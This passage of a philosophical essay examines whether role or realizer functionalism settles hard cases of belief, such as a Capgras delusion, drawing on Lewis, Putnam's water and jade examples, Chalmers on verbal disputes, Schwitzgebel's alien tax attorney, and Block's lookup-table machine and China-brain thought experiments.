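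Barry Loewer and others reply that causes don't need to produce their effects in any strong sense. The effect only has to depend on the cause in the right way, so that the man would not have picked up the umbrella if he hadn't believed that it was raining. Loewer also objects that the exclusion argument would imply that most of the properties biologists and geologists study have no effects. But one event can depend on another without being caused by it. In some sense a storm would not have come if the barometer hadn't fallen, yet barometers don't cause storms. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Brian McLaughlin among the philosophers who doubt that accounts like Loewer's can distinguish causes from mere by-products.

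Other replies deny that the role state and the neural state compete as causes. Stephen Yablo compares them to red and scarlet. If a driver brakes for a scarlet light but would have braked for any shade of red, it seems more accurate to say she braked because the light was red. Nobody would say she braked for two separate reasons, as a man might die from two bullets striking him at once. Karen Bennett argues that the neural state and the role state differ from the two bullets because the role state must be present whenever the neural state is. Shoemaker suggests that the role state has some but not all of its realizer's causal powers. For example, a neural state might both move an arm and show up on a scan, but only the first power would belong to the belief.

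These replies seem plausible for total realizers. But a core realizer doesn't guarantee the role state, since the same cells could have done something else in a differently connected brain. A pattern in memory doesn't guarantee a belief the way being scarlet guarantees being red. So role functionalists who use Yablo's or Bennett's reply probably have to count much more of the brain as the realizer.

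Even if role functionalists can answer the exclusion argument, they face a causal problem of their own. If pain just is having a state that typically causes wincing, then saying that someone winced because of pain explains little. In *Epiphenomenalism for functionalists*, Beebee (2017) points out that most recent solutions to the exclusion problem assume that mental properties are distinct from their effects. She argues that these solutions can't work without this assumption, because a cause must be distinct from its effect.

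Louise Antony and Joseph Levine reply that mental states have effects that don't follow from their definitions. Psychologists might discover, for example, that pain makes people more resilient. Their reply saves some causal claims, but most people also want to say that pain causes wincing. Role functionalists could keep that claim by leaving wincing out of the definition of pain. They could also define belief without mentioning assertion, and then say that the woman calls her husband an impostor because she believes that he is one. But then her saying so would no longer be part of the role, and they would have less basis for deciding whether she has the belief.

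Realizer functionalists have a clear advantage here, but it is smaller than it first appears. Lewis needed the attribute of having pain, which is a role property, to say what human and octopus pain have in common. If the exclusion argument shows that role properties cause nothing, then having pain, in Lewis's sense, causes nothing either. He can still say that pain causes wincing, but he can't say that the person and the octopus both recoil because of something they share unless he adopts one of the role functionalist's replies.

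### Could this belief have been something else?

Lewis thought that experiences are identical to physical states, though not necessarily so. This is consistent with the fact that nothing could have failed to be itself. On the realizer view, the state that is someone's pain is necessarily that state, but it might not have been pain. In *Philosophy of Mind and Cognition*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson illustrate this with curare. If curare is the most insidious poison, then that poison could not have failed to be curare, but it could have failed to be the most insidious poison, since there might have been a worse one.

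Many people find this hard to accept because they think a pain could not have existed without being a pain. Saul Kripke turned this thought into an objection. Some words are rigid, which means they pick out the same thing whether we are talking about how the world is or how it might have been. "Water" and "H₂O" are both rigid, so if water is H₂O, it could not have been anything else. If "pain" and "C-fiber stimulation" are rigid too, then pain could not merely happen to be C-fiber stimulation. *On Leaving Out What It's Like* presents Kripke's further argument that we can explain away the appearance that water might not have been H₂O, but can't do the same for pain and C-fiber stimulation.

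According to *Metaphysics of Pain; Semantics of 'Pain'*, Kripke and Lewis ultimately disagree about whether "pain" is rigid. Lewis held that it isn't and that it works like "the winning number" in his lottery example. On his view, if C-fiber stimulation had played the role of a tickle, it would have been a tickle, and something else would have been pain. This fits the intuition that whatever feels like pain is pain, since Lewis thought that being pain and feeling painful were the same thing. But it conflicts with the intuition that this very pain had to be a pain.

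Role functionalists can treat "pain" as rigid, meaning that it names the same property in every possible situation. They say it names the role property, which is the property of having some state that plays the pain role. Even if a different state had played that role, having a state that played it would still have been pain.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think physicalists who are sympathetic to functionalism have to choose between two views. If mental states are realizers, they can have the effects we normally think they have, but no state is essentially the kind of mental state it is. If mental states are role states, they are essentially mental, but Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson don't think role states can have those effects. They choose the first view to keep the effects, and so accept that pain could have been something else. A role functionalist who accepts Yablo's or Shoemaker's reply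 to the exclusion argument will deny that there is any need to choose.

This consequence seems much easier to accept for belief than for pain. Few people would insist that a pattern of brain cells that is now a belief had to be one, just as few would insist that the person who is now president had to be president.

### Do the two views disagree about who believes what?

So far, the dispute has been about what mental words name and what the things they name can do, and it might not affect who has which beliefs. In *Functionalism and type-type identity theories*, Jackson, Pargetter and Prior list two claims that identity theorists with functionalist sympathies usually make. The first is that every instance of a mental state is an instance of a brain state. The second is that being in a mental state is having an internal state that plays the relevant role. They ask whether such theorists should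 also make a third claim, that the type of mental state is a type of brain state. Role functionalists reject the third claim but can accept the first two, and the second already specifies when someone is in a mental state.

Suppose that a diver and an octopus both see a crab in a jar. In each, seeing the crab causes an inner state that, combined with hunger, leads to reaching for the jar. Suppose too that these states play the role of believing that there is a crab in the jar, both in these two individuals and in their species. Role and realizer functionalists will then agree that the diver and the octopus both believe there is a crab in the jar. Role functionalists will add that the two are in the same mental state, while realizer functionalists will say they are in different ones. But if someone removes the crab unseen, both kinds of functionalist will agree that the diver and the octopus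 are now mistaken.

The woman with the Capgras delusion is different. Suppose again that she has the usual pattern in memory, but that damage has left it driving only her speech. Suppose also that the pattern is the core realizer, that only the core realizer matters, and that speech alone isn't enough for the role. Lewis would say that she believes her husband is an impostor, because she is in the state that plays the role in people generally. A role functionalist who follows the Stanford Encyclopedia's definition of functionalism would say that she doesn't, because that definition requires a state that is playing the role in the individual.

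Either view is compatible with her having the belief or lacking it. A role functionalist could define believing as having some state or other that plays the role in people generally, which would give Lewis's answer. A realizer functionalist could identify her belief with whatever state plays the role in her, and conclude that she has no such belief. The table shows the four combinations.

| What is the belief? | If the state must play the role in her | If the state must play the role in people generally |
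|---|---|---|
| The realizer | She doesn't believe it | She believes it |
| The role state | She doesn't believe it | She believes it |

The answers vary by column but not by row, so her doctors can leave open what the word "belief" names. They still have to decide whether to ask what the pattern does in this woman or what it does in most people.

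## What should happen to a hard case once the realizers are fully known?

Suppose the woman's doctors learn everything about the pattern in her memory, including what it does in her and in other people. Should they then agree on whether she believes that her husband is an impostor? That depends partly on what sort of word "belief" is. A discovery can settle whether some words apply to a doubtful case, while other words leave informed people with a choice. The usual examples are "water" for the first kind and "jade" for the second.

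### Water and jade

People could recognize water long before Henry Cavendish discovered its composition in the 18th century. In *Meaning and Reference*, Hilary Putnam (1973) imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the lakes are filled with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition, abbreviated XYZ. He thought visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" meant the same on both planets, then correct themselves when they discovered that the local liquid was XYZ. In his view, XYZ was never what people on Earth called water, even when nobody could tell the two apart.

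Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* supports this with an example about gold. Suppose a piece of metal passes every test for gold that Archimedes could carry out, but has a different structure from gold. Archimedes would have called it gold. Now suppose he watches new experiments in which the metal separates into two different metals when it melts. Putnam thinks Archimedes would begin to doubt that it was gold, and would agree that it wasn't once he heard about its structure. His doubt would be a case of epistemic resistance, and facts about the metal would remove it.

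This works only if the samples share a hidden structure. Putnam accepts that the liquids in our lakes might have had nothing important in common except superficial features, and that anything with enough of those features would then have counted as water. Among diseases, tuberculosis turned out to have a common underlying cause, but some others turned out to be only clusters of symptoms.

Jade can be either of two minerals with different compositions. The Chinese traditionally carved nephrite, which contains calcium, magnesium and iron. The American Museum of Natural History's *Jade by Any Other Name* describes how the French chemist Augustin Damour analyzed a Chinese carving in 1863 and found a somewhat harder stone, which contains sodium and aluminum instead. He named it jadeite. Chemists could now tell the two stones apart, but no further analysis would have shown whether the word "jade"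 covered both, and people went on using it for both.

LaPorte (2004), in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, argues that such choices are common in science. As Metapsychology's review of the book explains, Chinese speakers who came across jadeite were in the same position as the visitors to Twin Earth, since they had found a familiar-looking material with an unfamiliar structure. After some debate, they extended their word to the new stone. LaPorte thinks they could just as properly have refused. He also thinks scientists changed the meaning of "fish" to exclude whales, rather than discovering that whales aren't fish.

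Longy (2018), in *Do we need two notions of natural kind to account for the history of "jade"?*, argues that LaPorte's account of jade fails. If LaPorte is right about science in general, water is a less clear case of discovery than Putnam supposed. But there still seems to be a difference between Archimedes' metal, which hardly anyone who understood the evidence would want to call gold, and jadeite, which informed people could reasonably have classified either way.

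A kind can have two varieties without being like jade. Kim points out that every emerald is either African or non-African, yet people can still use what they learn about African emeralds to predict what the others are like. If beliefs depend on different brain regions in different people, the two groups of beliefs might be like emeralds from different continents or like jadeite and nephrite, depending on whether findings about one group carry over to the other.

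### Two senses of "fully known"

A neuroscientist might know the physical makeup of a brain state completely without knowing its functional organization, meaning what typically causes it and what it typically causes. Similarly, a locksmith who X-rays a bicycle lock can learn the shape and position of every disc, but she may still not know which positions free the bolt, or what happens if someone pulls while one slot is slightly out of line.

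A perfect recording of the dog in the toy theory would have shown groups B and C both active whenever a full bowl was in view. An experiment that silenced group C was needed to show that C played no part in making the dog drink. Someone who knew every physical fact and every law of physics could perhaps have calculated the result instead, but no actual doctor knows that much.

Lewis's argument requires knowledge of functional organization. Its second premise is that a neural state occupies a certain role, which is more than a description of the neural state. Lewis also distinguished two findings that physiologists might make. Let r stand for a set of neural states and T for everyday psychology with variables in place of its mental terms. The weaker finding is that r fits the theory:

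T(r)

The stronger finding is that r fits it and nothing else does:

for every x, T(x) if and only if x = r

The stronger finding is enough to show that these neural states are the mental ones. With the weaker finding, a second set of states might fit everyday psychology equally well, so we can draw the same conclusion only if we also assume that everyday psychology is true and that just one set of states fits it.

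Lewis would also want to know about other people. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he withdrew his earlier way of posing the problem, which was to work out what Karl believes from the physical facts about Karl alone. That would be the right question if Karl were unique, but he is human, so facts about other people matter too.

So if the woman's doctors still hesitate after seeing a complete map of her brain, their hesitation is not evidence against any kind of functionalism, because the map may leave out the facts that functionalists consider decisive. A fair test has to give people knowledge of both the individual and others of the same kind.

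### Four forecasts

Four views of what the word "belief" names each lead to a different forecast about where people who fully know the realizers should still hesitate. Each forecast needs some premises that a defender of the view could reject.

Suppose first that "belief" works like "water" and names the natural kind found in clear cases, such as the belief that one has a head. Suppose also that the clear cases share one hidden structure, which any hard case either has or lacks. Then people who are unsure whether a hard case is a belief are missing a fact, and their doubt should end when researchers find the structure and check the case for it. Belief's functional role would help researchers find samples, much as the look and taste of water did, but the structure would be the final test.

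The premise that the clear cases share a single structure is the most doubtful. If they have two very different structures, "belief" covers two kinds of thing, as "jade" does. If they have nothing hidden in common, superficial features determine what counts as belief. Even if a single structure is discovered, there might be some room for choice. Putnam notes that which properties are important depends on people's interests, so "water" can mean the chemically pure substance in one context and the contents of Lake Michigan in another.

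For Lewis, "belief" names the state that best fits the role in the appropriate population, as long as it fits well enough. So full knowledge of the realizers settles any case with one good occupant and a clear population. But if speakers have never settled how good a fit is good enough, how much each part of the role counts, or which population is appropriate in unusual cases, then cases involving near-realizers, ties or unclear populations can stay open however much people know.

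This forecast fits two of the ways Elliott thinks Lewis's theory can fail to give an answer. In what Elliott calls trade-off indeterminacy, there is no precise way to measure fit, or one way of matching brain states to mental states does better on belief while another does better on desire. In folk-theoretical indeterminacy, everyday psychology is unclear. Elliott thinks such trade-offs are very likely to arise, but he doesn't expect either problem by itself to make most people's beliefs indeterminate. His argument about swapping Lennie and George is far more damaging, because it leaves everyone's beliefs indeterminate on Lewis's definition as it stands. So the forecast that full knowledge settles ordinary cases depends on the further assumption that some repair, such as a preference for natural states, excludes the gerrymandered ones.

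Role functionalists should expect semantic resistance wherever the role is only partly filled, since a state can play more or less of a role and ordinary usage seems to set no exact minimum. Ties should trouble them less than they troubled Lewis, since someone with two states that play the role still has some state that plays it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that functionalists require exactly one set of states to fit in each individual, but a role functionalist has little reason to insist on this.)

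Role functionalists who look only at what a state does in the individual will have some hard cases that Lewis does not. One example is a woman in a state that plays half the role of belief in her but the whole role in everyone else.

Psychofunctionalists take the role from scientific psychology, so they should expect hesitation to end in two stages. Psychologists have to agree on the role before anyone can check whether the hard case fits it. Oddly, research on entirely different people could change the verdict on the woman, because it could change the role. This forecast assumes that psychologists will agree on a role, and that it will be close enough to the everyday one to deserve the name "belief". If the choice between realizer and role leaves the verdict open, it may also stay open after the science is finished.

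| What "belief" names | Hesitation should end if | Hesitation should remain if |
|---|---|---|
| The natural kind found in clear cases | Researchers find one shared structure and check the hard case for it | Clear cases have several structures or none |
| The best occupant of the role (Lewis) | One state fits the role well in a clear population | The best state is only a near-realizer, two states tie, or the population is unclear |
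| Having some state that plays the role | The role is filled, or hardly filled at all | The role is partly filled |
| What fits the role in scientific psychology | Psychologists settle the role and then the case | They can't agree on a role, or the agreed role leaves the case open |

### A role with five clauses

Clipp (2020), in *Delusions as Hetero-Dynamic Property Clusters*, lists five features that philosophers generally associate with belief. They can serve as a simple five-clause role:

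1. The state responds to evidence.
2. The person cannot take it up or drop it at will.
3. Together with desires, it guides action.
4. It coheres with the person's other beliefs.
5. The person relies on it in every practical setting.

Clipp adds that real beliefs often fall short on some of these.

Suppose that explorers find three species of clever animal, A, B and C, living beside a river with an old bridge. In each species, seeing a cracked plank puts the animals in a state that typically keeps them off the bridge, even when there is food on the other side. No animal can enter or leave this state at will.

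In species A, the state also meets the other three clauses. It disappears when the animals see somebody replace the plank, it stops them from planning routes over the bridge, and it affects them in the same way in every setting, day and night. In species B, the state is also constant across settings, but it survives the repair, and the animals keep planning routes over the bridge only to balk when they get there. Species C is like species B except that the state affects the animals only after dark. The state therefore meets five clauses in species A, three in species B and two in species C. Suppose too that all the states that guide these animals follow the same pattern, and that nothing else in species B or C comes closer to the role of belief.

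If a state is near enough when it meets most of the clauses, counting the clauses equally gives a definite answer for every species. A and B have beliefs, and C does not. Unequal weights can change these answers. The table shows the results when one clause counts three times as much as each of the others, for a maximum score of seven.

| Weighting | Species A | Species B | Species C |
|---|---|---|---|
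| All clauses equal | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Action counts triple | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Evidence counts triple | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

If a state needs more than half the points to count as a belief, all three species have beliefs when action gets extra weight, but neither B nor C does when evidence gets extra weight. The explorers could know every fact about these animals and still disagree about the weights. Some clauses might also be compulsory. Lewis considered this possibility for the platitude that introspection is reliable, and suggested that a set of states violating it might not even be a near-realization of everyday psychology. If responding to evidence were compulsory for belief, B and C would lack beliefs however the other clauses were weighted.

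So on Lewis's account A is a clear case, while B and C are semantically open. B is the stronger candidate because it passes when the clauses count equally, and C doesn't. Role functionalists should say much the same, because A fills the role completely and B and C fill it partly. Psychofunctionalists would wait for a better list of clauses. If psychologists found that responding to evidence and cohering with other states belonged to one mental system, and that the other clauses had little to do with it, they might drop the other clauses. B and C would then score zero, even though nobody had learned anything new about either.

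Someone who thinks "belief" names a natural kind would not be satisfied with any of these scores. They would ask whether the animals' states have the structure found in clear human cases, which might be a form of information processing rather than a type of brain cell. Species A could turn out to be like Archimedes' metal, which passed all the familiar tests for gold but wasn't gold. Species C could turn out to have the right structure, with something preventing most of its usual effects.

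The comparison between Lewis and the role functionalists changes if all three states occur in a single species. Lewis's rule gives the name "belief" to the nearest realizer if there is only one. The state that meets five clauses would be belief and the others would not, even if meeting three might have seemed enough when no other state came nearer. But a role functionalist who looks at each individual could still say that the three-clause state partly fills the role in an animal that has only that state.

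This matters for human hard cases, since some state presumably fits the role of belief well in most people. Lewis should say that the woman has a belief if her odd state is that same state with some of its effects missing, but not if it is a different state. He could still leave open whether it is the same state, which depends on how much of the brain the state includes. A role functionalist who applied the role to people generally and also reserved the name for the best-fitting state would reach the same verdicts as Lewis, so the contrast comes from those two rules and not from the choice between role and realizer alone.

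### Telling the two kinds of resistance apart

The most direct evidence of whether a disagreement about a hard case is semantic is whether new facts about the state change people's minds. If an explorer says that species B believes the bridge is unsafe, and withdraws this on hearing that the state survives a repair, then her earlier opinion depended on a mistake about the state. If two explorers know everything about the state and still disagree, their disagreement is probably semantic. But a change of mind may not show that the earlier opinion was mistaken. If LaPorte is right about whales, people who stopped calling them fish after learning some biology had adopted a new meaning of "fish", and a survey of opinion before and after would not distinguish this from a discovery.

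A second sign is deference to experts. Putnam argued that every community has a division of linguistic labor, in which many people use a word but only some can recognize what it applies to. The New Statesman (2025) gives the example of someone who can't tell kinds of mushroom apart but still refers to chanterelles, because enthusiasts can identify them. If people treated "belief" this way, they would accept a specialist's verdict on whether an animal had beliefs, even when it conflicted with their own impression.

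However, they might defer about some words and not others. A review of LaPorte's book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that experts persuaded the public to stop calling whales fish, but did not encourage anyone to change their use of "jade". And people can defer to others about language as well as about the world. Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, shows this with a story from William James about a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps turning to face him. The man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but he is never behind it. People who agree about all these movements can still argue about whether he goes round the squirrel. Chalmers adds that both sides might defer to their community about what "go round" means. One side could then be wrong, but the argument would be just as pointless.

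Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. His test is to ban the word and have the parties look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about. Settling this new disagreement must also settle the original one, provided the parties are reasonable. If they find such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly factual. Otherwise it is verbal, with one exception.

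Suppose two explorers disagree about whether species B believes that the bridge is unsafe, and they agree to stop using "believe" and close relatives such as "think" and "is convinced". One explorer may expect the animals to start crossing after watching others cross safely a hundred times, while the other explorer doesn't. If that was part of their dispute, observing the animals should help settle it. If they agree about every such prediction and about how the state works inside, their dispute was about the word. They may still disagree about whether everyday terms should follow scientific usage, but Chalmers does not count that as making the dispute more than verbal, since it bears on the animals only through the meaning of "believe".

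He also suggests replacing the disputed word with several new ones. Let belief₁ be a state that meets at least three of the five clauses and belief₂ be one that meets all five. Species B has belief₁ but not belief₂, and both explorers can accept this. They might still disagree about whether an animal with only belief₁ could be to blame for leading another onto a dangerous bridge. That could be a substantive moral disagreement, which the single word "belief" may have obscured.

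The dispute between illusionists and a posteriori physicalists about consciousness may be only verbal. Illusionists say there are no conscious states, while a posteriori physicalists say there are and that they are physical. Both accept that everything concrete is physical. In *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism*, Papineau concludes that the two sides differ only over how to make an indeterminate term precise, and he advises them to stop looking for arguments that would settle the matter.

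Chalmers's test has an exception for words that have no adequate substitute. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, people who gave it up might be unable to state their moral disagreements, but they would still have them. Functionalists can reply that "belief" does have a substitute, since Lewis's method describes mental states without mental words. But a philosopher who thought that no description of causes and effects could capture belief would say that banning the word "belief" removes the subject of the dispute. So the test is less neutral than it appears, because it works best if something like functionalism is true.

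*Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* also makes a more general objection, that Chalmers assumes people control the meanings of their words and has no theory of what keeps a discussion on the same topic when new words replace an old one. This objection seems more serious for someone who wants to reform the word "belief" than for someone who only wants to find out whether two people disagree about an animal.

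### Boundaries that nobody can find

Timothy Williamson's epistemic theory of vagueness, or epistemicism, could erase the contrast between epistemic and semantic resistance. On this theory, there is an exact boundary between people who are bald and people who aren't, but nobody can know where it is. Someone who had counted every hair on a borderline bald man's head would still not know whether he was bald. An epistemicist could say that there is likewise a fact about whether species B has beliefs, and that the explorers hesitate only because they can't find it out.

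Even so, not knowing how a state works is different from not knowing exactly where a word stops applying, and more research on species B could remove only the first kind of ignorance. Chalmers makes a similar distinction when he imagines two epistemicists who know exactly how tall a man is but disagree about whether he is tall. They may mean the same thing by "tall", and one of them is right, but Chalmers still counts the dispute as verbal because it comes from their different opinions about what the word means.

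If semantic resistance includes ignorance of a word's boundary, the four forecasts still hold. Epistemicism changes only how we describe the cases that remain open. Lewis would say that it is neither true nor false that species B has beliefs, while Williamson would say that it is one or the other but nobody can know which. Both should expect fully informed people to keep hesitating, so their hesitation can't show who is right.

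### When the choice of a word matters

Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that calling a dispute merely verbal usually implies that people should drop it. Chalmers agrees that they often should, but he makes exceptions when something important depends on the word. Whether a killing counts as murder matters greatly to the person on trial, even if everybody agrees about what happened. Words such as "torture" carry so much disapproval that applying them to an act can change how people respond to it.

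"Belief" can matter in the same way. Whether a witness lied depends on whether she believed what she said, and a jury has to decide that even if her state of mind meets only three of five criteria for belief. When the facts don't settle where the boundary lies, people can ask which boundary would serve their purposes. The review of LaPorte's book finds no benefit in persuading the public that birds are dinosaurs, because most people's reasons for sorting animals have little to do with evolutionary history. A court and a memory researcher might similarly have good reasons to draw the boundary of belief in different places.

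## What do we say about imagined minds whose insides are fully described?

A philosopher who invents a creature can state how it works, whereas no doctor will ever learn everything about the woman's brain. If people still hesitate over what the creature believes, the reason can't be a missing fact about its insides. Imagined cases therefore test the four forecasts more directly than real ones do. Their weakness is that most of the published verdicts come from the philosophers who invented the cases, who expect readers to agree but haven't polled them.

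### An alien tax attorney

In *Two-Layer Metaphysics*, Schwitzgebel (2024) describes Rudolfo, who arrives by spaceship from Alpha Centauri. He learns English, Chinese and Esperanto, naps at the bottom of lakes and finds work as a tax attorney. Rudolfo files his clients' returns by April 15, says sincerely that taxes are due then, and worries when a client might be late. If he hears that someone filed on April 1, he concludes that they met the deadline. He also has the conscious experiences one would expect. Schwitzgebel doesn't specify what Rudolfo's brain is like, or whether he has one.

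Schwitzgebel says that Rudolfo believes taxes are due on April 15, and it is hard to disagree. Schwitzgebel is a dispositionalist: he thinks that to believe something is to be disposed to act, feel and reason in a characteristic pattern. He poses a dilemma for anyone who instead ties belief to a particular inner architecture. If we can tell what Rudolfo believes about the deadline without scanning him, then the right dispositions are enough, and the requirement about architecture adds nothing. If we need the scan, then Rudolfo's clients don't yet know whether their own attorney believes that taxes are due, which is absurd.

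Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, supports the same conclusion with an invented word. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan acts, feels and reasons about them just as she does, but because his deep architecture is different, we say that he "schmelieves" it. We would soon want a third word for what Trina and Jordan have in common. That word would be more useful than the other two, and it would be the only one we could apply to new acquaintances before examining their brains. Schwitzgebel concludes that the third word's meaning is what we meant by "believe" all along, "or should have meant".

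Those are different conclusions. If we meant it all along, then Rudolfo was always a clear case of a believer. If we only should have meant it, then counting him as one might change the word's meaning, as LaPorte thinks biologists changed the meaning of "fish". Schwitzgebel himself thinks everyday ideas about belief conflict, with some treating beliefs as hidden causes and others treating them as patterns, and he accepts that we could make the idea of belief precise in more than one way.

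Even so, Rudolfo counts against the prediction that "belief" works like "water". If it did, his clients should be ready to take back what they said about him once a scan showed an unfamiliar structure, as Putnam's visitors to Twin Earth took back the word "water". They seem unlikely to do so. The case fits the role functionalists' prediction much better, since Rudolfo fills the whole role and hardly anyone hesitates to say he has beliefs.

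### What counts as the surface?

Schwitzgebel calls his general position superficialism, the view that belief depends only on readily observed facts and not on deep architecture. Superficialists can disagree about which facts those are. A behaviorist would say that even a figure made of solid balsa wood has beliefs if it always acts like someone who has them. Besides behavior, Schwitzgebel counts conscious experiences and dispositions to draw conclusions or form intentions. He treats conclusions and intentions, which sound like inner states, as placeholders that Lewis's method of replacing mental terms with variables could remove.

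Schwitzgebel also considers the reverse of the Rudolfo case, in which a creature has an architecture as much like ours as possible but none of the dispositions that go with finding plaid dungarees hideous. It doesn't avoid buying them, think less of people who wear them, or agree with a friend who calls them ugly. He thinks we would deny that it finds them hideous. Lewis might not deny this if the creature is human and its state plays the role of this belief in other people, as with Karl.

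When someone has only some of the dispositions that go with a belief, Schwitzgebel expects people to disagree about whether she believes it, or to call the case in-between. Their judgment also depends on why the other dispositions are missing. A paralyzed woman who feels revolted by a pair of dungarees still seems to believe they are hideous, because her paralysis excuses her inaction. A woman who feels passionately sure of something, but inexplicably has no inclination to say it or act on it, is much harder to classify. Role functionalists should predict much the same judgments about a partly filled role, though this is one philosopher's estimate of what people would say.

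### Two layers

The philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that cognitive scientists explain belief by inner representations, so dispositionalists are at odds with the science. Schwitzgebel replies that a creature's dispositions make it true that it believes something, and its architecture produces those dispositions. He compares this to evolution, which requires only heritable traits that affect reproductive success. On Earth, genes are how this works, but biologists can study evolution at the level of traits or of genes.

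A realizer functionalist can accept nearly all of this. Lewis never required any particular architecture, so he can know that Rudolfo believes in the deadline without a scan. He needs one only to identify which of Rudolfo's inner states is the belief. The realizer functionalist can also say that this state causes Rudolfo to file the returns. A dispositionalist who counts filing them as part of the belief has trouble saying that the belief causes the filing, just as role functionalists had trouble saying that pain causes wincing. Schwitzgebel replies to this sort of point that we also say a glass broke because it was fragile.

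One of Schwitzgebel's readers raised a related difficulty. Bill knows when taxes are due but doesn't care, so he and a conscientious taxpayer behave quite differently in April, and it is hard to say what they share. A realizer functionalist can say that both are in the state that plays the role of this belief in people generally. Schwitzgebel has to say something like "Bill would file on time if he wanted to". He admitted that he found the criticism that such conditions are too hand-wavy somewhat persuasive.

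Lewis's own version of the view has a different problem with Rudolfo because it depends on a population. Suppose the state that makes Rudolfo file on time plays the role of a craving for oak in nearly all other Centaurians. Lewis's four considerations then produce the same three-way tie as for the mad Martian. Rudolfo craves oak relative to Centaurians. He has no belief about the deadline relative to humans, since no human is ever in that state. He believes that taxes are due only relative to the few Centaurians like him. But learning about the other Centaurians would hardly make his clients doubt that he knows the deadline. A realizer functionalist who wants the natural verdict should ask what the state does in Rudolfo himself.

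### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a machine that suggests Rudolfo's clients could discover something inside him that would change their minds. Its programmers have listed every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one side's remarks make sense. To keep the replies in character, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with A, picks one at random, and types that conversation's second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

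Nobody could build this machine as described. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, and that an hour's conversation needs about 100 of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. But Block is arguing against a definition of intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. For that, he needs only a case that is logically possible.

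The machine has this capacity, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, because its internal process would still be so simple.

Block uses a story about a man called Jones to answer the possible objection that he has just given "intelligent" a new meaning. Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. People who discover this stop thinking he is a genius without changing what they mean by "genius", because their earlier opinion rested on a mistake about how he chose his moves. Someone who judges Aunt Bertha intelligent after chatting with the machine, then changes her mind after reading its specifications, is in the same position. She seems to be responding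 to new facts rather than redefining a word.

The example also applies to action. If a creature's senses can register only finitely many patterns in a given time, programmers could in principle record a suitable movement for every sequence of them. Suppose the scan shows only a huge table of this kind inside Rudolfo. Anyone who shares Block's verdict on the machine should then deny that Rudolfo believes anything about taxes. Schwitzgebel can reply that a table has no conscious experiences, so this isn't Rudolfo as he described him, but a superficialist who counts only behavior can't give that reply.

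Functionalists of both kinds can explain why the machine lacks beliefs. If a judge tells it that a bridge is unsafe, the only internal change is to its place in the list. The news produces no state that combines with others to yield conclusions and plans. The machine's later remarks about the bridge make sense only because somebody wrote them in advance. So no state in the machine plays the role of belief, and learning this should end any hesitation about whether it has beliefs.

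Block's other example in the same paper suggests that it doesn't matter what the machine is made of. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our movies. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours, as if engineers had made different choices in designing the two species. For instance, one species might reason directly in its spoken language, while the other first translates sentences into a code that makes their logic easier to follow. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent.

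Block also considers an objection that resembles Schwitzgebel's argument about schmelief. It holds that creatures that process information very differently from us may lack intelligence but have "shmintelligence", and that we have no grounds for calling ours better. Block answers that his machine isn't intelligent because its processing lacks a certain richness, not because it differs from us. He admits that he can't say exactly what that richness is. Together, his two examples imply that some kinds of inner organization rule out thought, but that no single kind is necessary for it. This fits the functionalists' forecasts but not the forecast based on one shared structure.

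### A nation for a brain

If inner organization is what matters, anything organized like a person should have a mind. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, tests this with a body that looks human but has a nation for a brain. He starts from a simple version of functionalism on which a complete table of instructions describes a person's mind. Each entry gives the output and next state for one combination of current state and input. The government of China gives each of a billion citizens a radio and one entry to carry out. For example, when satellites display the letter G and a certain signal comes in, one citizen sends a signal to the body and changes the letter to M. For an hour, the nation and the body together follow the same table as you.

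Block doubts that this system has any mental states, and especially that it feels anything. That is awkward for functionalists, who should expect no hesitation once they know that it has the right states. It doesn't help them to object that the system might be very slow, because, as Block points out, we could meet intelligent beings whose conversations we could follow only by time-lapse photography.

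Block uses another story to reject the idea that the system seems mindless because its parts have minds of their own. In a distant part of the universe, creatures smaller than electrons fly tiny spaceships that behave exactly like our elementary particles, and they assemble the ships into what passes for oxygen and carbon. You settle there, and after a few years of eating and breathing you consist mostly of these ships. Block thinks you would still think and feel pain as before, because nothing in the workings of your nerve cells would have changed.

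Replacing all of a person's matter seems to leave the mind unchanged, while the nation raises doubts. One difference is that psychologists and neurologists could not detect any change in the person, but their theories of the human brain don't apply to the nation. We can't tell from the nation alone whether the psychological or the neurological theories matter, since it differs from us in both information processing and biology. The Martians also process information differently from us, and nobody doubts that they think, so an unfamiliar mechanism doesn't rule out a mind if it is rich enough.

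The doubts about the nation may not be very reliable. William Lycan imagined shrinking to the size of a molecule and standing inside somebody's sensory cortex, where it would seem equally absurd that the bouncing molecules had anything to do with experience. Block concedes that this changes people's intuitions. He tries to avoid the problem with a version in which one small person does everything the crowd did, so the crowd can't distract us.

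We can ask whether the nation has beliefs without asking whether it is conscious. Suppose its artificial body sees a cracked plank in a bridge, plans a route that avoids the bridge, and warns others to stay off. It seems much easier to grant that the system believes the bridge is unsafe than that it feels afraid. If so, much of the doubt about the nation concerns consciousness, a question functionalists about belief can set aside.

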